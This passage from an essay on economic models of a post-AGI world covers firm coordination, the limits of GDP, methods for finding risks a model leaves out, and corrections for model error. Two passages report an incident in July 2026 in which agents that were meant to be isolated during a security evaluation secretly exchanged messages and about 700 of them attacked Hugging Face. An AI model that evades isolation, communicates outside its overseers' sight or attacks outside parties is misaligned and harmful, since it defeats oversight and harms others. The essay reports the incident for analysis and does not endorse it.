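Sytsma assumes that agents work together without trouble. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) reject this assumption in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* They argue that the timing of any transformation depends on how well AI agents coordinate as well as on how skilled each one is. They develop the argument in their working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), using an economy of fourteen people.

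Six of them are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing. Six are writers, with the opposite scores. The last two are coordinators, who score 1 at both but help others work together. A firm needs both skills, and its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two, which is low if either average is low. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5.

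If a firm's average coordination score is *c*, output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1. Coders and writers score 0.75, so a firm of them does best with six members. At 0.9 the best size is 16 or 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At a score of 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, and one giant firm can outcompete all the others.

Imas and colleagues then add AI that anyone can copy for a cost of 1 per copy. At first it only matches the average person working alone. Everyone keeps a job, because balanced human teams still beat identical copies. But the copies lower the price of what people make, so the pay of coders and writers falls from 4.15 to 2.90, and that of coordinators from 2.41 to 1.30. If the AI then surpasses every person at coding and writing but stays poor at coordination, coordinators, who score worst on individual tests,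 become the best paid at 0.48, while coders and writers earn 0.39.

If AI instead becomes better at coordination, it mainly affects firms. Above a score of 1, one giant AI firm takes over any market large enough for it, while human firms survive in a small niche market. Some coordinators lose their jobs because the AI no longer needs them.

Whether jobs disappear slowly or suddenly also depends on how firms are organised. For this comparison, the paper raises what people can get without working from a quarter to 1. When people and AI work in the same firm and the AI slowly improves at its tasks, the firm gradually sheds its specialists, from 4.58 to none. (The model allows fractions of a worker.) When people and AI work in separate firms and AI coordination improves, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI firms then become cheaper than human ones,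 and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. This happens well below the threshold of 1, so a modeller who watched only for giant firms would miss it.

Coordination limits the size of each firm much more than it limits total output. If firms work best with seven copies, investors can start a million firms of seven. Sytsma's assumption that more agents produce proportionally more is therefore reasonable for work that small teams can do. He also adds agents to the total one by one for research, but this is more doubtful because some research projects need hundreds of people who understand each other's work.

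*Organizing Intelligence* relaxes the assumption about firm boundaries and keeps most of the others on Kulveit's list. In its model, people's tastes don't change, ownership is secure, and each copy of an AI counts as one unit. All firms, including the giant one, break even because a rival could always enter the market. A real firm whose costs fall as it grows might keep rivals out and charge far more. Anyone using the paper to study monopoly profits would first need to change the assumption that rivals can always enter.

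### When real GDP stops measuring welfare

All these models measure success by real GDP, the value of what an economy produces after removing the effect of changing prices. It works well when people buy roughly the same goods each year, but becomes ambiguous when AI makes some goods nearly free and leaves the prices of others unchanged.

Suppose that people buy 100 films and 100 restaurant dinners, at $10 each. AI then makes films so cheap that people buy 10,000 of them at 10 cents each, while dinners stay the same. Total spending is $2,000 both before and after. Measured at the old prices, output has grown from $2,000 to $101,000, a factor of about 50. Measured at the new prices, it has grown from $1,010 to $2,000, so it has roughly doubled. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which here means that output grew tenfold. But nobody has time to watch a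 hundred times as many films, so people may be hardly better off.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. A $5 cure for Alzheimer's disease would add almost nothing to spending. Statisticians would have no earlier price to compare it with, and may record little more than a fall in spending on nursing homes.

The failures on Kulveit's list make this worse. If AI systems buy things for purposes of their own, GDP may include goods that no person ever uses. If AI can shape what people want, even a rise in human consumption is hard to interpret. The goods may also not do what they are supposed to. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it. Firms would then deploy more and more output that nobody has verified, and the economy could fill up with what they call counterfeit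 utility. For example, an unchecked safety inspection counts towards GDP at its full price even if it missed a fault that later causes a collapse.

Despite these problems, GDP is still a reliable way to tell whether the economy has changed, since real GDP would almost certainly reflect it if AI transformed most industries. Someone who wants to know whether people's lives have improved should also look at things that depend less on prices, such as health, free time, and whether people can afford food and housing.

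### Evidence that an assumption is failing

People watch employment more closely than any other figure, but it may be one of the last to change. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. In the fourteen-person economy, specialists lose 30 percent of their pay while nobody loses a job. Stable employment is therefore weak evidence that the old assumptions still hold. A fall in pay isn't conclusive either, because a recession can also cause one. It is more useful to compare pay in occupations that AI can do with pay in similar occupations that it can't.

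For the split between capital and labour, the strongest evidence would be a link between pay and the price of computing. Restrepo's result implies that once AI can do a job, the wage for that job should approach the cost of the computing needed to do it. If translators' pay started to fall whenever computing became cheaper, that would suggest that the market had begun to price their work as a kind of capital. If their pay kept rising for several years while computing costs fell, that would be evidence against Restrepo's result, at least for translators.

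To check assumptions about firm boundaries, researchers can measure how output grows when more agents work on the same task. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese press report on the DeepMind essay, gives an exponent of 0.48 to 0.68 for today's AI teams, so doubling a team raises its output by 39 to 60 percent. An exponent of 1 would mean that output grows in proportion to team size. Studies cited in *Organizing Intelligence* also point to poor coordination. Teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 percent worse.

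In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues cite this as a breakdown of coordination, since the agents were not doing their assigned task. But the 700 agents also worked together towards a goal that nobody had set them, so an exponent measured on assigned tasks could underestimate what agents can do together on tasks they choose themselves.

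The other assumptions are harder to monitor because nobody routinely collects the data. To test whether preferences are stable, researchers could give a random half of a group AI shopping assistants, take them away after a year, and check whether the two halves' preferences still differed. To test whether only people consume, statistical agencies would have to record which purchases no person ordered or used. Early signs that property rights are weakening might include courts that cannot enforce judgments against companies run by AI, or owners paying for private protection of assets that the state used to protect.

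Imas told Patel that economists lack even basic figures on how consumers respond to changing prices, and that the main American database of job tasks is of low quality and rarely updated. These gaps affect nearly every model in this field. Until someone fills them, the best general sign that an assumption has failed, which follows from Hendry and Mizon's work, is a forecast that misses in the same direction year after year. A single bad year can be chance, but three or four in a row, all too low or all too high, are a good reason to recheck the assumptions before adjusting any parameter.

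## Searching for risks the model does not contain

Modellers have to look outside a model's equations to find the risks it leaves out. This is hard because people are bad at noticing what is missing from a list.

### A car that will not start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge an incomplete list of causes. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. Engineers draw them for nuclear reactors, but the one in this study showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

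Some participants saw a tree with three of the six main branches missing. Their instructions warned them that the remaining branches probably did not cover everything. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing failures to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports results for two groups of students and for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience.

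| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree, per 100 | "Other" on the pruned tree | "Other" if fully adjusted | Share of missing failures moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 | 41% |

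Participants attributed most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could see. In the first group, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 in 100, although participants had no new information about batteries. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. So an incomplete list can make the listed risks look larger and the total risk look smaller.

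Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. This seems a little harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41 percent of the failures and the students moved 16 percent. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and lay people, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust completely.

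There are at least three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may count a missing cause under a branch that remains, for example by treating a bad starter cable as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested all three and found that failing to think of the causes was a broad problem and that ambiguous categories made it worse. Trust in the tree's author did not explain the effect. So a general warning that a list may be incomplete probably won't help much, and people need a method that brings specific missing causes to mind.

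### Comparing published lists

The easiest method is to read other people's lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) brings together many of these lists for AI. Its 2025 revision covers 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications, sorted into 24 subdomains such as privacy, competitive dynamics and governance failure. The classifications mention an average of 8 subdomains each, with a range of 1 to 19.

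A team that copies a single list, even the best one, will therefore miss whole categories that other people have already published. (The revised paper gives the best source's coverage as 70 percent, but 19 out of 24 is 79 percent. The 70 probably survives from the first edition, for which FM Magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported the same figure when there were 23 subdomains.)

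The first edition drew on 43 documents. Slattery and colleagues then added 22 more, which led to only one new subdomain, for risks from many AI systems interacting. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* later counted more than 1,700 risks from 74 sources, still in 24 subdomains. The taxonomy may look nearly complete because its categories are broad enough to hold almost anything. A reader can file most surprises under "lack of capability or robustness", just as participants in the fault-tree experiments could file a starter fault under the battery. The sources also cite one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 74 independent searches would be.

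The choice of lists matters too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate a large collection of governance documents against the same taxonomy. The least covered subdomains included power centralization, the economic devaluation of human effort, and multi-agent risks. All three would matter a great deal after AGI, and a team that read only laws and policies would find little about them.

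Even the full taxonomy has no subdomain for financial crises or for a spiral of falling demand, and the Anthropic Institute's economists acknowledge that their own model omits both. A team modelling the economy should therefore also read risk lists from outside AI, such as those that central banks keep. Risks that only one source mentions deserve particular attention, because the team is least likely to have thought of them.

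### Imagining that the model has failed

Members of a team often know about problems they haven't mentioned. The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, is a way to bring these out. The leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason each until they have read them all.

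For a scenario model, the leader might say that it is 2040, wages have done the opposite of what the model showed, and the government that relied on the model is in serious trouble. Participants first write their explanations alone because people tend to follow the first idea they hear. The premise also makes criticism less awkward, since everyone has been asked to explain a failure, so nobody has to argue that the boss's plan is bad.

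The premortem method draws on an experiment in *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was certain and whether it was in the past or the future. People who treated the event as certain gave longer explanations with more concrete detail. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference. So the useful part of a premortem is probably the leader's insistence that the failure definitely happened.

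Klein wrote that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The experiment doesn't support "correctly", because it measured the explanations people gave without checking whether they were right. A later study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had people assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. That is useful if the team was overconfident, but people can lose confidence in a plan without finding its real flaws.

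A premortem can only draw on what its participants know. If refrigerator engineers in 1950 had held a premortem on how their coolant gas might cause a worldwide disaster, they would probably have written about poisonings, fires and explosions, since they had no reason to think about ozone.

### Combining factors systematically

People who imagine failures also tend to tell familiar stories. Morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, makes them consider combinations that nobody would think of unprompted. The team lists the factors that matter, gives each a few possible values, and goes through every combination. A small grid for an economy after AGI might look like this:

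| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Who controls the most capable AI | One company; several companies; a state; nobody |
| Who owns the capital | A few people own all of it; most people own some; AI systems own all of it |
| What most people live on | Wages; payments from the state; returns on their own capital |
| What limits the number of AI copies | A shortage of chips; almost nothing |

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, some of which contradict themselves. Most people can't live on returns from their own capital if a few people own all the capital, or if the AI systems own it all. Each of these two contradictions rules out 8 combinations, which leaves 56.

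In one of the 56, several companies control the most capable AI, AI systems own all the capital, and most people live on payments from the state. The state would then tax AI systems instead of its citizens' work. Governments that live on oil revenue often need their citizens' consent less, and this one could end up serving the companies that control the AI systems it taxes. A model that treats taxes as a fixed percentage of income would never show this risk.

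A team should cross out only contradictory combinations and keep those that merely seem unlikely. For example, most people could still live on wages in an economy with almost unlimited AI copies, because customers might go on paying for human baristas and ballerinas. If a team deletes whatever it finds implausible, the grid will have the same blind spots as the team.

Larger grids are still manageable. Ten factors with four values each produce more than a million combinations, but only 720 pairs of values. A team that spends a minute on each pair can find the contradictory ones in 12 hours, and a computer can then delete every combination that contains one. The main weakness is that the grid can't supply a factor nobody listed. The refrigerator engineers could have examined every combination of leak rates, valve types and scrapyards without considering the upper atmosphere, unless someone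 had added a factor for where the gas goes next.

### Playing out a crisis

A grid describes situations but doesn't show how people would respond to them. In a tabletop game, players have to decide what to do about an invented crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers 26 games about economic and social disruption from AGI, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Most had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players included former government officials, business and civil-society leaders, and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia.

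In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers much faster than retraining or unemployment insurance could respond. They also feared that a few AI companies might become as powerful as governments. The United States faced a dilemma, because adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, but slowing down could cause it to fall behind. Games are good at finding such conflicts because players have to choose. The Anthropic Institute's model contains no rival country and no government that has to make this choice.

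A model can in turn help to judge the players' concerns. They worried that income tax revenue would shrink just as more people needed support. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, total wages hardly change, so a flat tax on wages would raise about as much as before. But revenue would fall if the tax took a higher share from the well-paid office workers who lose income, or if total wages fell further than they do in that scenario.

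RAND's researchers chose the crises, so the players were mostly looking for the consequences of a disaster that someone had already thought of. One organisation also designed all twenty-six games, so they provide less independent evidence than games designed separately would. The way RAND summarised the games may matter even more. The researchers used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then checked the result, which is a sensible way to find what many groups agreed on. But the most useful remark for a modeller may be one that a single player made once, so someone looking for unmodelled risks would do better to read the original notes for remarks that came up in only one game.

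### Keeping the storytellers away from the odds

All these methods produce stories, and someone then has to judge how likely each one is. The people who invented a story are a poor choice to judge it. Slovic and colleagues point out that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows. In the 1970s, for example, leading researchers on recombinant DNA raised some remote dangers in public and soon regretted it, because many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

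*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the two jobs to different groups. The idea comes from a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium towards the northeast. No such attack has happened, but the details allow the insurers to calculate what they would lose.

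The paper divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that God alone knows about. Each round of the procedure is meant to move one catastrophe from the unknown group to the imagined one:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including who does what at each stage.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
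3. The underwriters also follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into one estimate of the risk.
5. The agency publishes the story and the estimates.
6. The agency writes a new story, and the underwriters start again.

The underwriters did not write the story and have no stake in it, so they can decide that a terrifying event is extremely unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues hope that this will prevent panic as well as complacency. But it won't prevent panic if the underwriters are frightened too, and a single inflated estimate could then lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology for no good reason. The paper's mathematics suggests that such false alarms are most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset an inflated one.

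The paper also calculates how much an analyst underestimates losses by never speculating. Suppose the underwriters expect a certain catastrophe once in 200 years, with losses of $400 billion, which averages $2 billion a year. Suppose also that an analyst who studies only past events has a 25 percent chance of hearing about this risk anyway. On average, she will underestimate the annual loss by 75 percent of $2 billion, or $1.5 billion.

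This formula measures the distance from the underwriters' estimate, which could be wrong. The paper assumes that an analyst can't improve on that estimate without speculating, so the calculation can't prove that speculation improves accuracy. No one can compare the estimated loss with a real one until the catastrophe happens. The authors accept that the best way to learn whether their procedure is useful is to try it.

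Adding detail to a story makes the damage easier to estimate but the probability harder to interpret. The chance of a bomb at a particular corner on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, while the chance of a similar attack somewhere in the United States is larger. The agency therefore has to say which class of events each story represents and make sure it doesn't count the same class twice.

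If the stories are published, terrorists could learn from them, and a misaligned AI system could look for harmful actions that nobody had yet described. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, although this makes it harder to share what people have learned. They expect writers to favour events that resemble past ones or fall within their own expertise, so they recommend varied teams. They also warn that a group that has speculated a lot may become too confident that little remains to be found.

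According to the paper, another round is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and pricing the story. To apply this rule, the agency needs some idea of how much is left to find.

### Estimating how much is still missing

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later count the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works for lists. Software engineers apply it to reviewers' lists of faults to estimate how many faults the reviewers have missed.

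Suppose two teams search separately for risks missing from a model. One lists 30 and the other 24, and 12 risks appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 risks, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the missing risks, the total is 24 / 0.4 = 60. The two lists contain 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different risks, so 18 would remain unlisted.

Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes the estimate imprecise. A standard 95 percent interval for these numbers runs from about 42 to 75 risks in total, so between 0 and 33 could still be missing. The estimate also depends on someone's judgment of when two entries describe the same risk. If a more lenient judge found 15 matches instead of 12, the estimated total would fall to 48, with 9 unlisted.

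The most doubtful assumption is that whether one team finds a risk has no bearing on whether the other does. Teams that have read the same books tend to find and miss the same risks. Suppose there are another 40 risks that neither team could have thought of. The teams' lists would not change and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100.

Well-known risks can also make the estimate too low. Perhaps all 12 shared entries are risks like mass unemployment, which every team would list. Without them, the teams have 18 and 12 risks left and none in common, and the formula gives no upper limit. The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the work between them, because they then overlap less than independent teams would. But most teams share blind spots, so it's safer to treat the estimate of 18 missed risks as a minimum.

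The Good-Turing method uses records of real events, rather than lists, to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has recorded before. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the central idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose an organisation has 200 reports of AI incidents, and 18 types of incident appear in only one report each. If one report is set aside at random, the chance that it is the only one of its type is 18 in 200, or 9 percent. In that case, its type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199 reports. The next report is in much the same position as the one set aside, so the chance that it will be of a new type is also about 9 percent.

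The 9 percent depends on how finely the organisation sorts its incidents. If it merged similar types until only 6 appeared once, the estimate would drop to 3 percent, even though the incidents were the same. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful a new type would be, and one could be worse than everything in the records even if most new types may be trivial.

It also assumes that future incidents come from the same process as past ones. That is reasonable for next month if people keep using similar AI systems in similar ways, but it is a bad assumption for a world after AGI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which about 700 AI agents took part, could hardly have happened in 2023, because nobody was running so many agents that capable. A low estimate based on the incident reports of 2023 would not have been a reason to rule out such an attack.

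### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

All these searches can find a risk only if someone can conceive of it or it has already happened. Scientists have a similar problem. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that they often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered.

Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors went on to accept. One of his examples is Charles Darwin, who thought that every part of a parent's body sends tiny particles to the reproductive cells, and that these particles build the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, though that idea would have fitted his evidence well. Stanford concludes that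 today's scientists are probably failing in the same way.

The main reply is that science now has far more scientists, better instruments and stricter methods than it did in Darwin's day. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out that most scientific work is recent. If the amount of work doubles every 20 years, seven eighths of all the science ever done comes from the last 60 years. He argued that the most successful theories have been largely stable over that period, so the failures of the nineteenth century are weak evidence about theories that have survived so much more testing.

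Stanford answered that modern science may be less adventurous because researchers depend on grants and on reviewers who prefer safe projects. The economist who commented on Kulveit's essay made a similar complaint about publishing work on transformative AI.

Fahrbach's reply is persuasive for chemistry, where thousands of laboratories would probably have noticed by now if the periodic table were badly wrong. It is much less persuasive for models of an economy after AGI. More people work on these models every year, but none of them can test their models by experiment, and many have read the same few papers. Stanford's argument gives good reason to expect every list of possibilities to be incomplete. It doesn't show how many possibilities are missing or how harmful they would be, so it can't settle how much probability to assign to a catch-all.

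People sometimes discover a new risk without trying to imagine disasters. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock measured coolant gases in the air over the Atlantic and found them almost everywhere he looked. He did not think they were dangerous. The American chemist Sherwood Rowland heard about the measurements and wondered what eventually happened to the gases. In 1974 he and Mario Molina proposed that the gases were destroying the ozone layer.

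## Deciding how much probability to leave for what the model omits

A modeller who has searched for missing risks still has to report a number. If her model gives a 1 percent chance of some disaster and she suspects the model omits something, 1 percent is probably no longer her best estimate. How far she should move from it depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and how likely the disaster would be if the model is wrong.

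### What more runs cannot fix

Modellers who are unsure of their parameters often run a model thousands of times, each time with random values from the ranges they consider plausible. If wages fall in 4,000 of 10,000 runs, the estimated probability is 40 percent, with a sampling error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10,000) = 0.0049, or about half a percentage point. A million runs would reduce the error to a twentieth of a point.

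This error measures only how close the 40 percent is to the figure that endless runs of the same model would produce. It would be just as small if the equations were wrong. For example, the 2 percent of Sytsma's runs in which Tool World beat Agent World has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points. But because he assumed that agents are safe, no number of runs would include one in which an agent caused a catastrophe.

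The spread of results across runs is more informative than the sampling error, but it reflects only the parameters the modeller chose to vary. A wide spread can give the false impression that she has allowed for everything.

### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to correct an estimate for the chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed. Let X be the event in question, and let A mean that the argument for the estimate is sound. X can happen when A is true or when A is false, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

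P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. The sum therefore becomes:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

A model gives only P(X given A), the probability of an event X if the model is sound (A). Suppose a model gives a 1 percent chance that US unemployment will exceed 10 percent within four years. The modeller thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is unsound, and that the risk would then be 10 percent. Her corrected estimate is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.028, or 2.8 percent. More than two thirds of this comes from the case in which the model is unsound.

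The corrected estimate is a weighted average, so it always lies between the model's figure and the risk if the model is unsound.

| Model's figure | Chance the model is unsound | Probability if it is unsound | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 20% | 50% | 42% |
| 99% | 20% | 50% | 89.2% |

Allowing for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong usually raises very low probabilities and lowers very high ones, but has little effect on those in the middle. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk estimated at one in a billion. The correction makes this risk a thousand times larger but adds only one in a million to it, which matters if a billion lives are at stake but hardly matters for a house fire.

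Doubting a model does not always change the probability of an event. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who plays a lottery with a billion players. Someone may have rigged the lottery, in which case the usual model of it is wrong. But nobody has more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance of winning is still one in a billion. To adjust a probability, the modeller therefore needs some reason to think the event is more or less likely if her model fails.

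No model is exactly right, so Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. They count an argument as sound if its background theory is adequate, the model that applies the theory to the case is adequate, and the calculations are correct. An economist might give the theory a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the model a 90 percent chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 99 percent chance of being correct. The argument is then sound with probability 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 80 percent. That leaves a 20 percent chance that it is unsound, the figure used in the unemployment example.

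History has examples of each kind of failure. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program gave results in imperial units and another read them as metric. A better check could have caught the lithium and unit mistakes, but not Kelvin's, because radioactivity was an unknown unknown in his day.

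### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, shortly before it started up. Some people feared that its collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, many of them more energetic, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

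The safety case for an earlier accelerator in New York had relied on this kind of argument. One influential analysis put the risk that the accelerator would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

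The safety argument did contain a flaw, which the experts had missed. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can live only on a planet that has survived, so they will find that theirs has survived even if most planets have been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion held up.

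For the new collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the number of deaths that society might accept. A disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody could claim such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not settle the question.

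According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure may be right if the physics is right, but an error somewhere in the physics is vastly more likely than that.

Still, it seems too strict to demand a special argument for going below 0.15 percent. Even if a safety argument is flawed, a black hole would have to form, last, and grow fast enough to do harm, and the analysis by Mangano and Steven Giddings gave a separate reason to doubt several of these steps. Many physicists would probably have put the risk below 0.15 percent before reading any safety report. The collider's safe operation since then proves little, because someone who put the risk at one in a thousand would also have expected it.

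Ord and colleagues accept that their formula applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and an estimate of one in a billion can be taken at face value, and a 10 percent chance that the estimate should be one in a million. The overall estimate still rises to about one in 10 million.

### Where the two new numbers can come from

To estimate how often arguments are unsound, one can look at how often similar work contains errors. Ord and colleagues cite several rates.

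| Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Retraction of biomedical papers, if every journal were checked as closely as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Wrong doses given in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real use that contain an error | About 88% |

The rates differ so much because they measure different things. Retraction usually requires a serious error that somebody has noticed, so the retraction rate is a minimum estimate of how often conclusions are wrong. Many spreadsheet errors don't affect the conclusion, so 88 percent is far too high. Neither rate includes cases where the calculation is correct but the model omits an important cause, which is the main worry with an economy after AGI.

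The probability of the event if the model is unsound is harder to estimate. The modeller can use the estimate she would have given before building the model, or a cruder method that does not share the model's assumptions. In the unemployment example, the 10 percent probability could come from history. US unemployment has exceeded 10 percent in two episodes since 1948, one in the early 1980s and one in 2020. Two episodes in just under 80 years give a chance of about 10 percent over any four-year period. This is only a starting point, since AI could make the next four years unlike the past.

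A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that all the arguments for it are unsound. If two arguments each have a 20 percent chance of being unsound, independently of each other, the chance that both are unsound is only 4 percent. If they rest on the same doubtful theory, that chance could be as high as 20 percent.

### How often experts' ranges miss

Even careful people often leave too little room for error. In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The value accepted today is about 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated error. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared many such measurements with later, better ones and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. Modellers of the post-AGI economy lack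 the physicists' good instruments and well-tested theory, so their errors are probably larger.

Nuclear engineers faced a problem closer to this one, because they had to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. In 1975, a study for the US nuclear regulator put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, which at that rate implies 0.7 accidents. There had been three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the last melted three cores. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design, but people often quote such estimates as if they applied to nuclear power in general.

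Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, for the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median expert said 8.6 percent, and the median superforecaster said 2.3 percent. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is fairly strong evidence against the 2.3 percent forecast, but it doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, since events with an 8.6 percent chance happen about one time in twelve.

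In a more recent case, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in late 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times.

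Other forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted in their scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

A group can use its own record to widen its ranges. If its 90 percent ranges have contained the outcome only 60 percent of the time, it should expect about four in ten of its future 90 percent ranges to miss. This works if the new questions resemble the old ones. For an economy after AGI, the past miss rate is better treated as a minimum, because the old questions did not involve a structural break of that size.

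### How the AI Futures Project adjusts its model

The AI Futures Project publishes both its model's output and its members' personal beliefs, so anyone can see how much they adjust the output. Its *AI 2027* forecasts relied on a simple model, which it replaced in December 2025 with the one described in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

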